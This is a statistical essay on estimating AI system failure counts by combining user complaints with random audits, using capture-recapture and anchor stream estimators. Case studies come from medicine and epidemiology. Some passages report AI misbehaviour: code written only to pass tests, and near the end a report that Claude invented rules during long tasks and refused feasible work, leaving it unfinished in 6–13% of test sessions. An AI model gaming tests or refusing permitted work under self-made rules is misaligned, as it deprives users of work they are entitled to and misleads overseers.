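To calculate an interval, the operator first finds the range of failure counts that is plausible given the audit. For code that only passes the tests, auditors found four failures. The exact Poisson method, which suits counts of rare events, gives a range of 1.09 to 10.24 for the expected number in such an audit, or about 270 to 2,560 failures in the month. Dividing the 60 confirmed complaints by these monthly totals gives reporting rates of 22% and 2.3%, the two ends of the interval. The interval is lopsided because the uncertain number is in the denominator.

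The audit found no privacy leaks, although users reported 16 that were confirmed, so calculating the ratio for leaks would require dividing by zero. By the rule of three, there were at most about 750 leaks in the month, so users reported at least 16/750, or about 2%, of them. The reporting rate could be as high as 100%, because the 16 confirmed leaks may have been the only ones.

Ranking the categories by confirmed complaints would mislead the operator, because fabricated facts make up half of all failures but only an eighth of confirmed complaints. Ignored instructions would appear to be more than six times as common as fabricated facts, and engineers might spend most of their time on them. The audit found 40 fabricated facts and 36 ignored instructions, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so either could be more common. But fabricated facts are between about 0.7 and 1.7 times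 as common as ignored instructions, well above the ratio of 0.16 among confirmed complaints.

Dividing each category's complaints by the overall reporting rate of 4% would leave the categories in the same order as the complaint counts. It would also give estimates of 2,500 fabricated facts instead of 10,000, and 15,600 ignored instructions instead of 9,000. Correcting the order requires a separate rate for each category. An operator deciding what to fix first also has to consider severity, since 16 privacy leaks may matter more than thousands of ignored instructions.

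The most reliable way to narrow a wide interval is to audit more of the outputs in which the failure can occur. Suppose coding tasks account for 100,000 of the million outputs. If auditors review 4,000 of these, they should find about 40 programs written only to pass the tests, which would cut the relative error from 50% to about 16%. This works less well for privacy leaks, which could turn up in any kind of conversation.

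### Partial pooling of sparse categories

If more auditing is too expensive, the operator can use partial pooling, which assumes that the categories have similar but not equal reporting rates. It pulls each category's estimate towards the group average, and the estimate moves further when the category has less data. Estimating each rate separately would leave the estimates for sparse categories very uncertain, and using the same rate for every category would ignore real differences.

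For the overlap estimator, statisticians use a beta-binomial model. The number of reported failures in each category follows a binomial distribution, and the reporting rates themselves vary between categories according to a beta distribution. Suppose the rates for various kinds of coding failure vary around 5%, and a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 38 describes them. The pooled estimate is then

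(reported failures + 2) / (audited failures + 40)

as if the auditors had seen 40 additional failures, two of them with complaints. If one of the four programs written only to pass the tests drew a complaint, the separate estimate is 25% and the pooled one is 3/44, or 6.8%. If none did, the estimates are 0% and 4.5%.

The ratio estimator requires a slightly different hierarchical model, because its uncertain quantity is the number of failures. Suppose the operator has good audit data on other coding failures, such as programs that crash and edits to the wrong file. On average there are 20 failures per confirmed complaint, a reporting rate of 5%. After sampling error is removed, the standard deviation between these categories is 10. If the failures per complaint follow a gamma distribution and the audit counts a Poisson distribution, the model again amounts to adding borrowed data:

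borrowed audit failures = (mean / standard deviation)² = (20/10)² = 4
borrowed confirmed complaints = 250 × mean / (standard deviation)² = 250 × 20/100 = 50

The factor of 250 is the number of outputs that each audited output represents. The pooled reporting rate for programs written only to pass the tests is then

(60 + 50) / (250 × (4 + 4)) = 110 / 2,000 = 5.5%

with a 95% interval from about 3% to 13%, compared with 2% to 22% before. If the other categories had varied twice as much, the model would have borrowed only one failure and 12.5 complaints, and the interval would run from about 3% to 18%.

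The extra precision comes from assuming that the categories are alike. The next table shows the result of applying the same borrowed data to two categories unrelated to coding.

| | Separate estimate | Pooled with coding failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code written only to pass the tests | 6% (2–22%) | 5.5% (3–13%) |
| Privacy leaks | at least 2% | 6.6% (3–24%) |
| Fabricated facts | 1% (0.7–1.4%) | 1.4% (1.0–1.9%) |

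For privacy leaks, the pooled estimate uses four audited failures and 66 complaints. All four failures and 50 of the complaints are borrowed. The estimate is about 240 leaks in the month, with an upper limit of about 530. The upper limit from the audit alone is 750, so pooling would have lowered it without the operator reviewing any more outputs. If users notice leaks less often than crashes, perhaps because the leaked data belong to someone else, the limit of 530 is wrong.

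For fabricated facts, pooling makes a good estimate worse, lowering it from 10,000 to about 7,300, because users report coding failures more readily than fabricated facts. Partial pooling generally lowers the average error across many similar categories but raises it for unusual ones. These include categories that users hardly ever report, which an operator needs to know about.

Even the estimate for code that only passes the tests is open to question, because users notice such code far less easily than a crash. An operator should therefore decide which categories to pool before looking at the results, based on how easily users can recognise each failure, and publish the separate estimates next to the pooled ones. It can also test the model by setting aside the audit data for a well-measured category and predicting its rate from the others. For fabricated facts, the coding failures would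 predict a rate between about 2% and 18%, but the audit gives 1%, so fabricated facts should not be pooled with coding failures. Three or four categories are too few to estimate how much the rates vary, so the analyst largely chooses how much to pool.

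## Combining complaints and audits with capture-recapture estimators

An operator can also combine the complaint log with the audit to estimate the number of failures more precisely. In the running example, the 800 confirmed complaints and the 80 audited failures are two incomplete lists of the same 20,000 failures, and about three failures appear on both. Capture-recapture methods estimate the total from this overlap.

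### Estimating a total from two lists

Ecologists first used these methods to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carry a mark, the marked fish probably make up about a tenth of the population. For people, researchers can hand out a memorable object, such as a bright bracelet, and ask in a second survey who received one. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, which describes this technique, traces such ratio estimates to at least 1787.

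Suppose list A contains a failures, list B contains b failures, and m failures are on both. F is the unknown total. If being on one list has no bearing on being on the other, the share of list B that is also on list A should match the share of all failures that are on list A:

m / b ≈ a / F
F ≈ a × b / m

The Lincoln-Petersen estimator divides the number of confirmed complaints (list A) by an estimate of the reporting rate. That estimate is m / b, the share of audited failures (list B) that also appear on list A. With 800 confirmed complaints, 80 audited failures and three outputs on both lists, the estimator gives 800 × 80 / 3, or about 21,300 failures.

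The formula fails if m is zero, and on average it gives too high a figure when m is small. Chapman's correction adds one to each count:

F ≈ (a + 1) × (b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

with a variance of approximately

(a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m) / [(m + 1)² (m + 2)]

For the running example, Chapman's formula gives about 16,200 failures with a standard error of about 7,100. Over many audits of this size, its estimates would average about 4% too low, and the bias grows as the overlap shrinks. In one simulation by Doerfler and colleagues, 13 people in a population of 250 had a disease, and the two lists shared about half a case on average. Chapman's estimates averaged 8.3 cases.

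Both formulas rest on four assumptions:

- The population is closed, which means that both lists cover the same set of failures. A month's outputs meet this condition if the complaints refer to that month too.
- Every failure on both lists is recognised as the same one. If the operator loses one of the three links, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate rises from 21,300 to 32,000.
- The lists contain no false entries. Counting all 2,000 complaints as failures would raise the estimate to about 53,000.
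- The lists are independent, so a failure on one is no more or less likely than others to be on the other.

Careful linking and review can take care of the first three assumptions. Independence is harder to ensure when both lists consist of voluntary reports.

### Two voluntary lists

An operator without an audit might use thumbs-down ratings and support emails as its two lists. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 failures are obvious and 18,000 are subtle. Users give a thumbs-down to 20% of the obvious failures and 1% of the subtle ones. They email support about 10% of the obvious failures and one in 300 of the subtle ones. Within each group, giving a thumbs-down doesn't change the chance of sending an email.

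| | Obvious failures | Subtle failures | All failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 400 | 180 | 580 |
| Email | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| Both | 40 | about 1 | about 41 |

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 580 × 260 / 41, or about 3,700 failures. This is too low because the same obvious failures attract both kinds of complaint, which makes the lists overlap heavily. The two lists together contain about 800 failures, so the reporting rate would appear to be 22% instead of 4%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 2,700 to 4,600, and collecting more complaints would narrow it without correcting the bias.

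Public health agencies use the same calculation to check how complete their reporting is. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* applies Chapman's formula to estimate the share of infections that reach the surveillance system. The estimate would be too high if severe cases were more likely to appear in both data sources.

Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues did not calculate a capture-recapture estimate in their Dutch hospital study, but their counts let us compare one with a record review. Staff reported 10 of the adverse events and patients reported 9, including one that staff also reported. Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 11 × 10 / 2 − 1, or 54 events, whereas the record review found 498.

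A single shared event is weak evidence that dependence between the lists explains the gap. Independent lists of this length would share at least one of the 498 events about one time in six. Chapman's formula also can't give more than 109 with lists this short, even if they share no events. Staff and patients tended to report different kinds of event, which would reduce the overlap. On a six-point scale of how preventable an event was, events reported by staff averaged 4.60 and those reported by patients averaged 2.38.

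The patients' own reports provide clearer evidence of dependence. Three of their nine events appeared among both the informal complaints and the legal claims. However the other six were split between these two lists, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be at most 12. Two independent lists of six events each, drawn from 498, would share 0.07 events on average, not three. Presumably patients who make a legal claim have often complained to the hospital as well.

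Dependence can also make the estimate too high. In *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada*, fewer people than expected appeared in both surveys, and the estimated totals exceeded the accepted figure of 1,500 to 2,000. The researchers acknowledge that some people from the first survey may have avoided the second, but they argue that the accepted figure was too low because it came from a needle exchange's register, which left out drug users who were not clients. The overlap alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Two complaint channels for an AI system could be dependent in the same way if users who have pressed the thumbs-down button don't bother to write an email.

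With three lists, analysts can estimate some of the dependence among them. *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017* fits a log-linear model to three sources, with an interaction term for each pair. The data are seven counts, one for each combination of lists on which a case can appear, and estimating the model's parameters takes all seven. Analysts must therefore assume that there is no three-way interaction, and they can't test that assumption with these data.

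Other methods use what the lists record about each person. But any estimate still has to extrapolate from people on at least one list to people on none, as *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) explains in its application to deaths in Gaza. For AI failures, an operator could account for language, product and conversation length, but the most important factor is probably how easily the user could notice the failure, which no log records.

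### A random sample as one of the lists

A random audit solves this problem because every output has the same chance of selection. Even if users complain only about obvious failures, or only when they are angry, the audit will contain about 0.4% of the failures they reported and 0.4% of those they didn't. However skewed the complaints are, the two lists are independent as long as the audit is a random sample drawn after the complaint window has closed.

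The operator also knows the chance of selection, which permits a much better estimator than Lincoln-Petersen. Let u be the number of audited failures without a complaint, so that b = m + u. The Lincoln-Petersen formula then becomes

F ≈ a × (m + u) / m = a + u / (m / a)

The first term counts the confirmed complaints. The second scales up the failures that only the audit found, using m / a, the share of confirmed complaints that turned up in the audit. In the running example this share is 3/800, or 0.375%. There is no need to estimate it from three outputs, because the operator chose to audit 4,000 of 1,000,000 outputs and therefore knows that the sampling fraction, ψ, is 0.4%. Using the known fraction gives the anchor stream estimator:

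F ≈ complaints × PPV + u / ψ
= 2,000 × 0.40 + 77 / 0.004
= 800 + 19,250 = 20,050

The next table shows how each estimate would change if the audit still found 80 failures but a different number of them had a complaint.

| Audited failures with a complaint | Lincoln-Petersen | Chapman | Anchor stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64,000 | 32,400 | 20,550 |
| 3 | 21,300 | 16,200 | 20,050 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 13,000 | 19,800 |
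| 7 | 9,100 | 8,100 | 19,050 |

One additional match lowers the Lincoln-Petersen estimate by a quarter and the anchor stream estimate by about 1%. Missing a link between a complaint and an audited output changes the anchor stream estimate just as little. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the number of failures in the audit, which could easily have been 70 or 90 instead of 80.

The anchor stream estimator is equivalent to a stratified estimate in which the operator divides the month's outputs into those with a complaint and those without.

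| | With a complaint | Without a complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs in the month | 2,000 | 998,000 |
| Failure rate | 40% | 77 / 3,992 = 1.93% |
| Estimated failures | 800 | 19,250 |

The audit includes 3,992 outputs without a complaint and eight with one, three of which are failures. Multiplying each stratum's size by its failure rate and adding the results again gives 20,050. Lyles and colleagues prove this equivalence for their disease tests, with volunteers and non-volunteers as the strata. The equivalence explains why the method works without a theory of who complains, because a complaint only determines an output's stratum.

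The same weighting works for averages. Suppose reviewers rate severity on a seven-point scale, and reported failures average 5 while unreported ones average 3. With a reporting rate of 4%, the average severity of all failures is 0.04 × 5 + 0.96 × 3 = 3.08. Lyles and colleagues tested this approach in simulations of a blood marker that tended to be high in people who volunteered for a test. In one setting, the true average was 1.785, but the average among volunteers was 2.904. Combining the volunteers' data with a random sample gave the right average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 instead of 0.24 for the random sample alone.

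### Errors among outputs without a complaint

In the running example, each failure that only the audit found adds 250 to the total. So does each sound output without a complaint that reviewers mistakenly call a failure. But if reviewers check all the complaints, mistakenly confirming one adds only one failure.

*MAM-AI* (2026), an evaluation of a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, had an extreme version of this problem. The researchers used an automatic detector, Lynx, to flag answers that might contain unsupported statements. To estimate how many such answers Lynx missed, they had GPT-5 judge 50 of the roughly 2,800 unflagged answers for each version of the system, so each judged answer represented about 56.

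GPT-5 checked the answers against only three retrieved passages and marked medically sound details as unsupported if the passages did not contain them, so longer answers fared worse. For the version using Qwen, flagged answers confirmed as hallucinations made up 0.97% of all answers, the lowest share in the comparison. After the researchers scaled up the verdicts on unflagged answers, the estimate was 96.0%, the highest. They report the scaled-up figures but warn that their size is unreliable. An operator can avoid the same mistake by applying one standard to both strata and having a second reviewer check every failure found among the outputs without a complaint.

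### Breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta

Ge and colleagues applied the anchor stream estimator to 1,029 breast cancer patients in the Georgia Cancer Registry. The patients were diagnosed between 2013 and 2015, lived in metropolitan Atlanta and had their first surgery at one of five hospitals. The researchers wanted to know how many had suffered a recurrence by May 1, 2022. Hospitals had reported recurrences for 83 patients, but some reports were wrong and many recurrences had not been reported. On that date the researchers drew a random sample of 200 patients, and trained staff reviewed their medical records.

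| | Recurrence found | No recurrence found | Patients sampled | Patients in the registry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported by a hospital | 14 | 3 | 17 | 83 |
| Not reported | 17 | 166 | 183 | 946 |
| All | 31 | 169 | 200 | 1,029 |

The reviewers confirmed 14 of the 17 reports in the sample, a PPV of 82%. They also found 17 recurrences among the 183 sampled patients without a report. The estimated total is

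83 × 14/17 + 17 / (183/946) = 68.35 + 87.88 = 156.2

The sampling fraction is 183/946, the share of unreported patients who were in the sample. This is slightly more accurate than 200/1,029 because the sample happened to include slightly more than its share of the reported patients. Hospitals had reported about 44% of the recurrences.

| Method | Estimated recurrences | Standard error | 95% interval |
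| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample alone | 159.5 | 23.7 | 113–206 |
| Chapman, treating every report as correct | 178.2 | 29.6 | 139–280 |
| Anchor stream | 156.2 | 20.7 | 119–199 |

Chapman's estimate is higher because it counts all 83 reports as recurrences, although only about 68 were. It is also the least precise of the three, even though it uses both sources. The anchor stream estimator's standard error is 13% lower than that of the random sample alone. Matching that precision with only a random sample would have required reviewing about 247 patients instead of 200.

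Doerfler and colleagues returned to these patients in 2025 with better information about the reports. Staff had by then checked 73 of the 83 reports and confirmed 67. Three of the 67 patients had also been in the random sample, where reviewers had found no recurrence, and Doerfler and colleagues counted these three as non-cases. That left 64 confirmed reports. Among the 965 other patients, 188 were in the sample and 19 of those had a recurrence, so the new estimate is

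64 + 965 × 19/188 = 161.5

with a standard error of 19.1 and a 95% interval from 130.1 to 203.5. The interval is narrower partly because the researchers no longer had to estimate the PPV from 17 reports.

The other improvement is the finite population correction, which matters here because the random sample covered almost a fifth of the patients. Without it, the standard error would be 22.3. The correction matters more in larger samples. When Doerfler and colleagues simulated a sample of half the population with 500 cases among 10,000 people, the estimates had a standard deviation of 17.3. The corrected formula gave an average standard error of 17.3, while the uncorrected formula gave 27.8.

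The three conflicting verdicts are a reason for some caution, since both reviews followed the same protocol. If the reviewers of the random sample were wrong all three times, they missed three of the 15 recurrences among patients with a confirmed report. If they missed the same share among the other patients, the true total would be about 190, towards the upper end of the published interval.

### How much precision the complaints add

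Suppose reviewers check every complaint. The confirmed complaints then contribute no sampling error, and the audit only has to estimate the failures among the other outputs. Confirmed complaints make up a share r × p of the N outputs, which leaves N(1 − rp) others. The failure rate among these is

p* = p(1 − r) / (1 − rp)

and about n(1 − rp) of the n audited outputs come from this group. The variance of the estimated number of failures is therefore

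[N(1 − rp)]² × p*(1 − p*) / [n(1 − rp)]

Since 1 − p* equals (1 − p)/(1 − rp), this simplifies to

[N² × p(1 − p) / n] × [(1 − r) / (1 − rp)]

The first bracket is the variance for the audit alone, and the second shows how much the complaints reduce it. When failures are rare, the second bracket is close to 1 − r, so the gain depends almost entirely on the share of failures that users report, not on the number of complaints.

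| Reporting rate | Reduction in the standard error | Random reviews needed for the same precision without complaints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 2% | 4,160 |
| 20% | 10% | 4,980 |
| 50% | 29% | 7,920 |
| 80% | 55% | 19,680 |

The table assumes a prevalence of 2% and an audit of 4,000 outputs. In the running example, the standard error falls from about 2,210 to 2,170 failures, a negligible reduction.

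The formula agrees with the simulations. In one setting that Doerfler and colleagues tested, 500 of 10,000 people had a disease, 38% of those 500 were on the voluntary list, and a random sample covered a tenth of the population. The formula predicts that combining the list with the sample gives a standard error 79.5% as large as the sample alone does. The simulated standard deviations were 52.0 for the combination and 65.4 for the sample alone, which matches that ratio. Chapman's estimator did worse than the sample alone, with a standard deviation of 88.8.

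These calculations assume that the operator knows which complaints are justified. Ge and colleagues simulated what happens when only the random sample provides this information. Their population had 1,000 people, including 100 cases, and the random sample had 100 people. They made the voluntary test progressively less accurate, which lowered the PPV. The middle columns show the standard deviation of the estimated number of cases.

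| PPV | Random sample alone | Combined, PPV estimated from the sample | Combined, PPV known | Average estimate from naive Chapman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.72 | 28.6 | 23.6 | 19.9 | 138 |
| 0.66 | 28.7 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 149 |
| 0.39 | 28.5 | 27.1 | 20.7 | 255 |
| 0.33 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 22.2 | 303 |

At a PPV of 0.33, combining the sources gave almost no improvement when the researchers had to estimate the PPV, because each random sample included only about 13 people with a positive voluntary test, too few for an accurate estimate. When the PPV was known, the standard deviation was 22% lower than for the random sample alone. Complaints with a low PPV can therefore still be useful, provided the operator separately reviews enough of them to estimate the PPV accurately.

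In the running example, estimating the PPV from only the eight audited outputs that received a complaint would cancel more than half of the small gain. Estimating it from a separate sample of 500 complaints keeps nearly all of the gain, and even 100 complaints would keep about 95%.

Conventional 95% intervals can also miss the true value too often when the audit is small. When Ge and colleagues reduced the random sample to 50 people, with a PPV of 0.72, these intervals contained the true number of cases only 88% of the time. Bayesian intervals, which they calculated by simulating many plausible sets of counts, contained it 95% of the time.

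### When to combine the sources

An operator that has already reviewed complaints to estimate the reporting rate can combine them with the audits without further review. It should not review more complaints just to improve the estimate of total failures, at least when users report few failures. In the running example, checking all 2,000 complaints adds as much precision as auditing about 160 more outputs at random.

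Combining complaints and audits is much more useful for a small deployment whose users report most failures. Suppose a company's coding agent completes 1,000 tasks in a month and fails at 100 of them. Employees report 60 of the failures, and auditors review 200 tasks at random. The audit alone would estimate the number of failures to within about 37, with 95% confidence. Adding the confirmed complaints narrows the margin to about 24. Without the complaints, auditors would have to review about 370 tasks to get the same precision.

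Complaints can also set a minimum for the number of failures when the audit finds none. In the earlier example of privacy leaks, reviewers confirmed 16 complaints but found no leaks in the audit. The anchor stream estimate is 16 + 0 / 0.004 = 16, and the simplest variance formula, u(1 − ψ)/ψ², gives a standard error of zero. The operator should instead report a range from the 16 confirmed leaks to the upper limit given by the rule of three.

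If users report few failures, the operator can supplement complaints with other sources. Ge and colleagues and Doerfler and colleagues recommend merging all the non-random lists into one, so that a case counts as reported if it appears on any of them. These lists may depend on each other in any way, because the random sample is independent of the merged list. For an AI system, the merged list could include complaints, support tickets and outputs flagged by an automatic judge.

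Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures, whether or not users reported them. The merged list would contain about 81% of all failures, and if reviewers checked everything on it, the standard error would fall by about 56%. Almost all of the improvement would come from the judge. But with a false positive rate of 2%, the list would have about 37,000 entries, so the operator would have to review a sample of them, as in the stratified designs described earlier.

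A change in users' behaviour does not bias the combined estimate. If a larger feedback button doubles the reporting rate next month, more failures will appear among the complaints and fewer among the audited outputs that received no complaint, but the estimated total will still be right on average. This requires a new random audit each month, because u, the number of failures that only the audit found, accounts for 19,250 of the 20,050 estimated failures.

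## Projecting failures from complaints between audits

An operator that can't afford a random audit every month can project the number of failures in the months between audits. It divides each month's confirmed complaints by the reporting rate from the last audit:

failures ≈ (complaints × PPV) / r

The complaint count and the PPV are current, because reviewers can check a new sample of complaints each month with little effort, but the reporting rate r dates from the last audit.

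### The error in a projection

In the earlier example of a projection, 3,000 complaints in the month after the audit gave 1,200 confirmed complaints and 30,000 failures. Suppose that month again had 1,000,000 outputs, and reviewers estimated the PPV of 40% by checking 500 of the complaints. As before, the squared relative errors approximately add up:

(relative error of the projection)² ≈ (relative error of PPV)² + (relative error of r)²
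= 0.0025 + 0.0145 = 0.0170

The relative error is therefore 13%, and the 95% interval runs from about 23,000 to 39,000 failures. Chance variation in how many users complain adds less than one percentage point to the error. If reviewers checked all 3,000 complaints, the PPV would have no sampling error, but the projection would still have a relative error of 12%. Most of that error comes from the audit, which found only 80 failures, and collecting more complaints would not reduce the audit's contribution.

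An error in the audit's estimate of the reporting rate affects every monthly projection until the next audit. If the estimate is 12% too high, each projection will be about 11% too low, and averaging a year of projections won't reduce the error. Comparisons between projected months are more reliable, because the error changes both months by the same factor.

Analysts can also use simulation to carry error in the reporting rate into their projections, as *Estimating efficacy of measles supplementary immunization activities via discrete-time modeling* (2020) does for Benin. The researchers estimated the reporting rate from births and reported cases between 2012 and 2014, represented its uncertainty with 10,000 random draws, and used the rate to scale infections through 2018. The draws cover the statistical error in the rate, but not any change in reporting after 2014.

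A change in the reporting rate scales the whole projection. If a new feedback button or a news story raised the rate to 6%, the true number of failures would be 20,000, which is outside the interval of 23,000 to 39,000 because that interval allows only for sampling error.

### More failures or more reporting

A new audit can distinguish between these explanations. It should find a prevalence of 3% if there were 30,000 failures and 2% if there were 20,000. The operator sets a cut-off between the two expected counts and picks the explanation on whose side the result falls. If p₀ is the lower prevalence, p₁ the higher one and n the number of outputs audited, the best cut-off lies z standard errors from both expected counts, where

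z = √n × (p₁ − p₀) / [√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))]

| Outputs audited | Expected count, 20,000 failures | Expected count, 30,000 failures | Cut-off for choosing 30,000 | z | Chance of the wrong choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 25 or more | 1.0 | 15% |
| 4,000 | 80 | 120 | 99 or more | 2.0 | 2% |

For a 5% chance of error in either direction, the operator needs about 2,600 outputs.

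These figures assume that only two prevalences are possible. In practice the operator must also allow for error in the old reporting rate. If the rate really rose from 4% to 6%, an audit of 1,000 outputs would show a statistically significant change only about a third of the time, and an audit of 4,000 about two thirds of the time.

### What changes the reporting rate

A redesigned feedback form usually produces a sudden jump in complaints, but only among users who have the new version. While investigating user reports that its coding agent, Codex, was performing worse, OpenAI added structured options to the feedback command and publicised it to get more reports (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). This helped engineers trace faults to particular hardware, but report counts from before and after the change were no longer comparable.

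An operator can measure the effect of a new complaint form by giving it to a random half of its users, since both halves should have about the same failure rate. Suppose reviewers check every complaint and confirm 400 from users with the old form and 600 from users with the new one. The new form has raised the reporting rate by about 50%, with a 95% interval from 32% to 70% if each complaint comes from a different user. If users with the old form still report 4% of failures, those with the new form report about 6%, and the operator can update the reporting rate without another audit.

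Publicity is harder to isolate because it reaches everyone at once. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue that can be a drug side effect, more than doubled after a warning in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* calls this the notoriety effect and adds that reports about similar drugs may rise too, which it calls the ripple effect. For an AI system, a jump in one kind of complaint would suggest publicity if it appeared across all models, including some that have not changed, and a fault in the model if it appeared in only one.

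Reporting can also change with a product's age. Reports about a new drug tend to increase for two years and then decline. Users of an AI system may also tire of giving feedback, especially if nobody answers. The operator can check whether people who complained in earlier months complain less now, although the rate at which they encounter failures may have changed too. Some will have stopped using the system. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who felt that the company ignored feedback described abandoning the product. If many dissatisfied users do the same, complaints will fall even if the outputs don't improve.

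The model's replies may also affect how users complain. If a new version apologises whenever a user objects, users may take the apology as confirmation and complain about sound answers, which would lower the PPV. Playtech.ro's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, which covers a dispute over Claude described below, reports the software founder Drew Breunig's point that a chatbot may apologise even when its original decision was justified, so an apology is weak evidence of a failure. A version that argues could instead talk users out of justified complaints, and confirmed complaints would then fall just as they would if the model had improved. Changes in the mix of users or tasks can also change the overall rate, even if each group reports as before.

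### Correcting COVID-19 tests with a random survey

During the pandemic, England had two sources of data on infections that were similar to complaints and audits. The public testing programme was large, but people with symptoms were much more likely to get a test. A survey called REACT tested random samples of the population about once a month. It was accurate nationally but too small to give precise figures for individual local authorities. In *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework*, Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) used the survey to measure the bias in the public tests and then corrected the local results.

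They expressed the bias as a single parameter:

δ = log[odds(tested | infected) / odds(tested | not infected)]

A δ of 3 means that the odds of having a test were about 20 times as high for infected people as for others. In an area with M people, of whom I are infected, suppose N people have a test and n of them test positive. Leaving aside errors in the tests themselves, the model is

n ~ Binomial(I, P(tested | infected))
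N − n ~ Binomial(M − I, P(tested | not infected))

When few people are infected, the chance that an uninfected person is tested is about (N − n)/M, based on the negative tests. The survey estimates I for each of nine regions, which together with the positive tests gives the chance that an infected person is tested. These two chances determine δ. The researchers smoothed δ over time, then applied each region's value to its local authorities and solved for the number of infections in each authority.

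Nicholson and colleagues checked the method by comparing the corrected estimates with REACT's own local results. The uncorrected share of positive tests was clearly too high. After correction, the average error in each of five survey rounds was between −0.08 and 0.03 percentage points. This is a fairly weak test because the correction used regional data from the same rounds. In a stricter test, the researchers left out the January 2021 round when estimating δ. The average error for that round was still only 0.05 points, though with wider intervals.

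The January result is better evidence for filling a gap between two audits than for projecting beyond the last one. The researchers had survey rounds from the previous autumn and from February, so they could interpolate the bias. An operator projecting forward has only the earlier audit, but it can correct its estimates for the months in between once the next audit is done.

The model also gives a different way to project failures from complaints. In the audited month of the running example, the odds of a complaint were 800/19,200 for failures and 1,200/978,800 for sound outputs. Their ratio is 34, so δ is 3.5. The next month's 3,000 complaints included 1,800 unfounded ones, 50% more than in the audited month. If δ stayed the same, users must also have become more likely to complain about failures, raising the reporting rate to about 5.9%. That gives 20,400 failures instead of 30,000.

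The difference arises because more failures would not by themselves produce more unfounded complaints. With 30,000 failures and an unchanged reporting rate, there would have been 1,200 confirmed and about 1,200 unfounded complaints, raising the PPV to 50%. An unchanged PPV therefore suggests that users became more willing to complain in general. It isn't proof, because a news story could increase unfounded complaints while failures also rose. A better form might also help only users who had found a real fault. δ would then rise, and a projection with a fixed δ would be too high. An operator can calculate both projections and treat a large gap between them as a reason to audit.

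### Complaints about Claude and Codex

The routing bug described earlier, which sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, was one of three faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. According to Anthropic, another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third was a compiler bug that could drop the most likely next word from consideration. Some users complained of worse answers, while others saw nothing unusual. Because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, the reports did not indicate a single cause.

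Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The compiler bug was also erratic, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

In the running example, a bug that misrouted 0.8% of requests would affect 8,000 outputs in a month. If a quarter of these failed, there would be 2,000 extra failures and, at a reporting rate of 4%, 80 extra confirmed complaints. That is a 10% increase, but sampling error alone makes a comparison of two such months uncertain by about 8%. Unsurprisingly, Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation.

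In its worst hour, the routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Routing was also "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. Someone who gets ten bad answers in a row may complain only once. The reporting rate per output would then fall as failures increased, and a projection from complaints would underestimate the number of failures.

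The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 overlapped less. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort to make it faster, then reversed the change on April 7. A bug introduced on March 26 repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions until April 10. From April 16 to 20, an instruction to write shorter messages reduced coding quality. Anthropic had tested that instruction internally for several weeks and found no problems, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

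Press coverage did not match these dates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on the complaints on April 14, when none of the three changes was affecting users with an up-to-date version. Complaints prompted by the coverage could have been about outputs from March, or about answers that were no worse than usual. An operator can separate these only by recording the dates of both the output and the complaint. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that the company's slow explanation amplified speculation, which is another way that a company's handling of complaints can affect how many it receives.

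OpenAI investigated a similar rise in complaints about Codex and reached a different result. Tibo reports that the team found several smaller problems and changes in how people used the tool, but no single large fault. One bug, which made the model switch languages mid-answer, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More people were also using Codex, and using it more often, which would increase complaints even if the failure rate stayed constant.

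In November 2026, some users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Anthropic denied training it to do so, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. A spokesman, Edwin Arbus, said that unfinished tasks might result from excessive caution. During long tasks, Claude sometimes made up rules and followed them so strictly that it refused to do things it could do. In Anthropic's own programming tests, Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying architecture with Fable 5.2, left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of sessions of medium and high difficulty, compared with 4% for the older Fable 5.1.

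The users' explanation may therefore have been wrong even where the failure they described was real. If the test results carry over to ordinary use, unfinished tasks became more common while the accusation was attracting attention, so failures and the reporting rate may both have risen. The complaint count can't show how much each contributed. Arbus asked affected users to send their session identifiers, which would let Anthropic check individual cases but not estimate how common they were.

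### When to audit again

How long an operator can rely on an old reporting rate depends on how quickly the rate changes. Suppose it drifts by a random amount each month with a relative standard deviation of s. If the monthly changes are independent, their squares add up, and after t months

(relative error of the projection)² ≈ 0.017 + s² × t

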